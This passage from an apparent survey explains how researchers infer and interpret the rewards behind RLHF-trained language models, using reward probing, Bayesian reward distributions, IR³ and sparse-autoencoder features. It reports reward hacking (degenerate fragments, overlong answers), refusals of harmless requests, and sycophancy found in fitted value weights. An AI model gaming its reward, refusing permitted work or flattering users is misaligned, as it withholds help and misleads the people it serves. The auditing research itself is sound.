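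We learn about these rewards in plain terms by probing them, much as Michaud and colleagues probed their reward networks. Adding toxic words to a harmless sentence made its reward negative, and removing them from a toxic sentence raised that sentence's reward. The researchers also kept the reward from each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight of these did about equally well at classification, but some gave large penalties for toxic text while others gave large bonuses for harmless text. The paper treats this variety as a strength because a user can choose among the rewards, but someone who wants to know what the model's training rewarded still faces the familiar problem that many rewards fit one behaviour.

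### Measuring the uncertainty

Several of the same researchers took up that problem in *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025), which inferred a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single one. They started with a broad distribution over the weights and narrowed it as they saw more pairs of answers, one from the trained model and one from the model before training. If the remaining rewards give a text conflicting scores, the auditor knows not to trust the verdict on it.

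Here too the true reward was known, a toxicity classifier in the main experiments and a model of helpfulness in others. For toxicity, the inferred reward ranked the trained model's answer above the earlier model's in 75% of pairs with a language model of 1 billion parameters and 77% with one of 8 billion. For helpfulness, the figure was about 73% at both sizes.

Bou and colleagues split the data into five rounds and trained a new model on the reward from each. The reward from the first round led to reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Training on rewards from later rounds produced fluent answers and reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward. An auditor who checked only how well the first reward separated toxic from harmless text could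 easily have missed the fault.

The distribution of inferred rewards also helped to detect tampering. The researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and compared the resulting outputs with those from clean prompts. The outputs from altered prompts had the wider spread of inferred rewards in 86 to 88% of comparisons, while a toxicity score distinguished the two groups little better than chance.

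The five-round procedure produced a much narrower distribution over rewards than a single round of fitting, but it ranked pairs no more accurately (75.2% against 76.0%). A narrow distribution can still be centred on the wrong reward. The distribution also covers only rewards that are linear in the model's internal representation, so an auditor learns how certain the weights are but not what they mean.

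*Learning from Failures* (2025) concentrates on the pairs for which an inferred reward is wrong or uncertain. It reports better results than standard IRL in synthetic environments with known rewards, using STARC distance as one measure.

### A reward from two models

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, present a method, written IR³, that infers a reward and then breaks it into named parts. It relies on a formula for what RLHF does. Training usually maximises the reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the baseline model. If training reaches the best possible trade-off, the probability that the trained model gives answer τ to prompt x is

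π_E(τ|x) = π₀(τ|x) e^(R(x,τ)/β) / Z(x),

where π₀ is the baseline model, R is the reward, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives

R(x,τ) = β log(π_E(τ|x) / π₀(τ|x)) + β log Z(x).

The reward is thus β times the logarithm of a ratio between two policies, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Suppose the baseline model gives a polite answer with probability 0.2 and a rude one with probability 0.8, and training changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The ratios are 3 and 0.5. With β = 1, their logarithms are 1.10 and −0.69, so the polite answer's reward is 1.79 higher. We could add 10 to both rewards, and a different number to the rewards for every other prompt, without changing the model's behaviour. We can therefore use the inferred reward to compare two answers to the same question, but not answers to different questions.

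Like log π in the corridor, this reward restates behaviour, but only what training changed. Anyone with both models' probabilities can calculate the ratio directly. If training stopped early, the ratio reflects the changes made up to that point, not everything the original reward favoured.

IR³ assumes that the observer can only collect answers from the two models. A neural network receives one answer from the trained model and four from the baseline, all to the same prompt, and learns to pick out the trained model's answer. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given answer is the trained model's is proportional to π_E/π₀, and so to e^R when β = 1. Given one polite and one rude answer from the example, the polite one came from the trained model with probability 3/(3 + 0.5), or 86%. Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels, which avoids having to sum over all 10^94 answers.

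Beigi and colleagues tested the method on models trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and the two agreed on 84 to 88% of pairs. GPT-4 preferred the answers of new models trained on the inferred rewards to those of the original models in 46 to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference. These results are strong evidence that the inferred reward carries most of the information in the true one, at least for models of about 7 billion parameters.

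### Breaking the score into features

The inferred reward is still a neural network, with 98 million parameters. To make it readable, IR³ uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an internal representation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The last step of the reward network is a weighted sum, so the reward splits in the same way:

R ≈ ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + … + c.

Here fᵢ is how active feature i is in a given answer, and ωᵢ is a fixed weight.

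To find the features behind reward hacking, the researchers collect examples of hacked answers and calculate how much each feature adds to their rewards. They flag a feature if it adds to the reward and its average contribution is more than two standard deviations above normal. They then use the flagged part of the reward to detect hacking. The table shows how often each score ranks a hacked answer above an ordinary one.

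| Type of hacking | Flagged features | Original reward | Simple rule for that type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting an artificial stand-in reward | 91% | 72% | 58% |
| Making answers too long | 88% | 68% | 79% |
| Refusing harmless requests | 86% | 71% | 63% |

The features also affect behaviour. Retraining the model with a penalty on the flagged part cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while the model still refused harmful requests about as often as before.

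The evidence for the feature labels is weaker. For each flagged feature, the researchers took the 100 passages from the hacked examples that activated it most and asked GPT-4o what they had in common. For overlong answers, the resulting labels fell into four groups, which were verbosity, restatement, caveats and padding. These passages all came from answers chosen for being too long, so a summary of them would probably mention wordiness whatever the feature responded to. This weakens the paper's claim to have discovered these groups without being told what to look for. The known rewards were used to test only the total score, not the labels. The method also needs roughly 100 to 500 hacked examples, so someone has to recognise a type of hacking before IR³ can explain it.

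A reward model can contain such features from the start. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes one whose score is a weighted sum of sparse features. The version for a language model with 8 billion parameters has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer. That is far fewer than the network has parameters, but still too many to take in at once.

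GPT-4o wrote these labels too. It described one feature with a positive weight as responding to technical or analytical contexts, such as calculations and programming. Two of the three example passages end with a final answer in a box, the usual format for mathematics problems. The feature might reward careful calculation, or it might reward text that looks like a worked solution. An auditor would want to know which, but can't tell from the label. A wrong label would leave every score unchanged, as would a wrong comment in one of GRACE's reward programs.

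Zhang and colleagues showed that changing the weights of safety-related features shifted the rewards for the texts they targeted and had little effect on others. *SAFER* (2025) tests its safety features by using them to choose which preference data to corrupt or clean. Both tests are evidence that the features affect the reward in roughly the expected direction. Neither test compares the features with a known reward, because both start from preference data, and nobody knows the true reasons behind those preferences.

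*SparseRM* (2025) comes closer to such a comparison in a case study on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether answers are true. Four of its ten most prominent features concern whether a statement is correct, but another is for "concluding or summarizing statements", which has no obvious connection with truth.

### Principles in plain language

Another approach skips the reward model and summarises the human comparisons. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) aims to find the list of at most n principles that best enables a language model to reproduce people's choices. A language model reads pairs of answers and proposes reasons for each choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method then merges similar proposals, tests how well each one predicts the choices, and keeps the best.

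They first tried it on artificial data with known principles. In one set of 30 comparisons, the hidden rules were to prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The recovered principles often closely matched the hidden ones. This comparison tests the words themselves directly, and the feature methods have no such test. However, the rules were simple, and each had ten clear examples.

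With real comparisons, it is harder to tell what the principles contribute, because the language model that applies them can already predict human preferences well. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed all the choices in a set of human judgements. GPT-4o matched only 27% of the reversed choices without principles, but 66% with principles inferred from other reversed examples. The principles brought no improvement on the original choices, so a high match rate there would not have been evidence for them.

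Clifford, Amir and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) that a list of principles doesn't determine a decision. Suppose the principles are "prefer accurate answers", "prefer polite answers" and "prefer short answers", and one answer is polite and short but wrong. A majority vote among the principles would select it, but a rule that puts accuracy first would reject it. In a weighted sum of features, the weights would settle the conflict, but the plain-language list doesn't include them.

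On three sets of preference data, a language model and a majority vote given the same principles made the same choice only 73% of the time. When two different language models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed about 73% of the time on which answer it favoured, while a single model run twice agreed with itself about 80% of the time. Some of the disagreement is therefore noise, but some comes from different interpretations of the wording.

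Rewriting vague principles raised the agreement between the language model and the majority vote to 78%, and both then predicted about 65% of people's choices, compared with 50% for guessing. A decision tree did slightly worse. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) leaves to express a majority vote among d principles when d is odd. With 31 principles, a tree therefore needs at least 32,768 leaves to express a rule that can be stated as "go with the majority".

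These data come from real people, so there was no known reward to compare with. The same is true of *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026), which uses sparse autoencoders to find features of answers that predict people's choices. Across seven datasets, a small number of readable features accounted for most of the preference signal. In an earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, five to ten features accounted for much of the signal in six datasets. If this result holds up, the reasons people express in such data may be simpler than the size of a reward model suggests.

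Movva and colleagues also distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. If both answers in every pair were equally long, for example, the data could not show whether people care about length, so leaving length out of a summary of the data would not mean that people are indifferent to it.

### Starting from named values

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, avoid the search for names by taking them from psychology. They use a model of polite speech that Yoon and colleagues had developed for people in 2020. Someone has baked a cake, the speaker privately gives it between one and five stars, and the language model chooses what the speaker would say from eight options, such as "not amazing". The probability of each remark u is proportional to

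exp(α(ω_inf U_inf + ω_soc U_soc + ω_pre U_pre)).

U_inf measures how well the remark lets a listener work out the true rating. U_soc is higher when the remark suggests a better rating, which makes the baker feel good. U_pre measures how well the remark conveys the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to show. This balance, φ, runs from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information. The three weights show how much each consideration counts, and α shows how consistently the speaker chooses the best remark.

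This is the maximum-entropy formula from the first section with three named features. Each conversation lasts one step, so a reader doesn't have to plan ahead. The model has five fitted numbers to account for the choice among eight remarks at each of five ratings, so it could clearly fail to fit. On held-out data, its mean squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random parameters, which are a weak baseline.

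The commercial models in the study, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had no known weights to compare with the fitted ones. Murthy and colleagues instead told the models what to aim for and checked whether the fitted values changed to match. Telling the models to be informative raised ω_inf and φ. They also trained open models on two sets of preference data, and the set designed to encourage truthfulness and following instructions led to a higher ω_inf than the one that emphasised harmlessness. Both results suggest that ω_inf, the informational weight, measures something like the weight a model gives to being informative.

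The social weight is more doubtful. When Murthy and colleagues told the models to make someone feel good, φ moved sharply towards kindness, but the main change in the weights was a rise in ω_pre and a fall in ω_inf. They interpret this as a sign of sycophancy, in which a model puts more weight on appearing kind than on being kind. It could also mean that a model built for human speakers separates a language model's behaviour into the wrong components. The researchers acknowledge that these three values may not be the ones that describe language models best.
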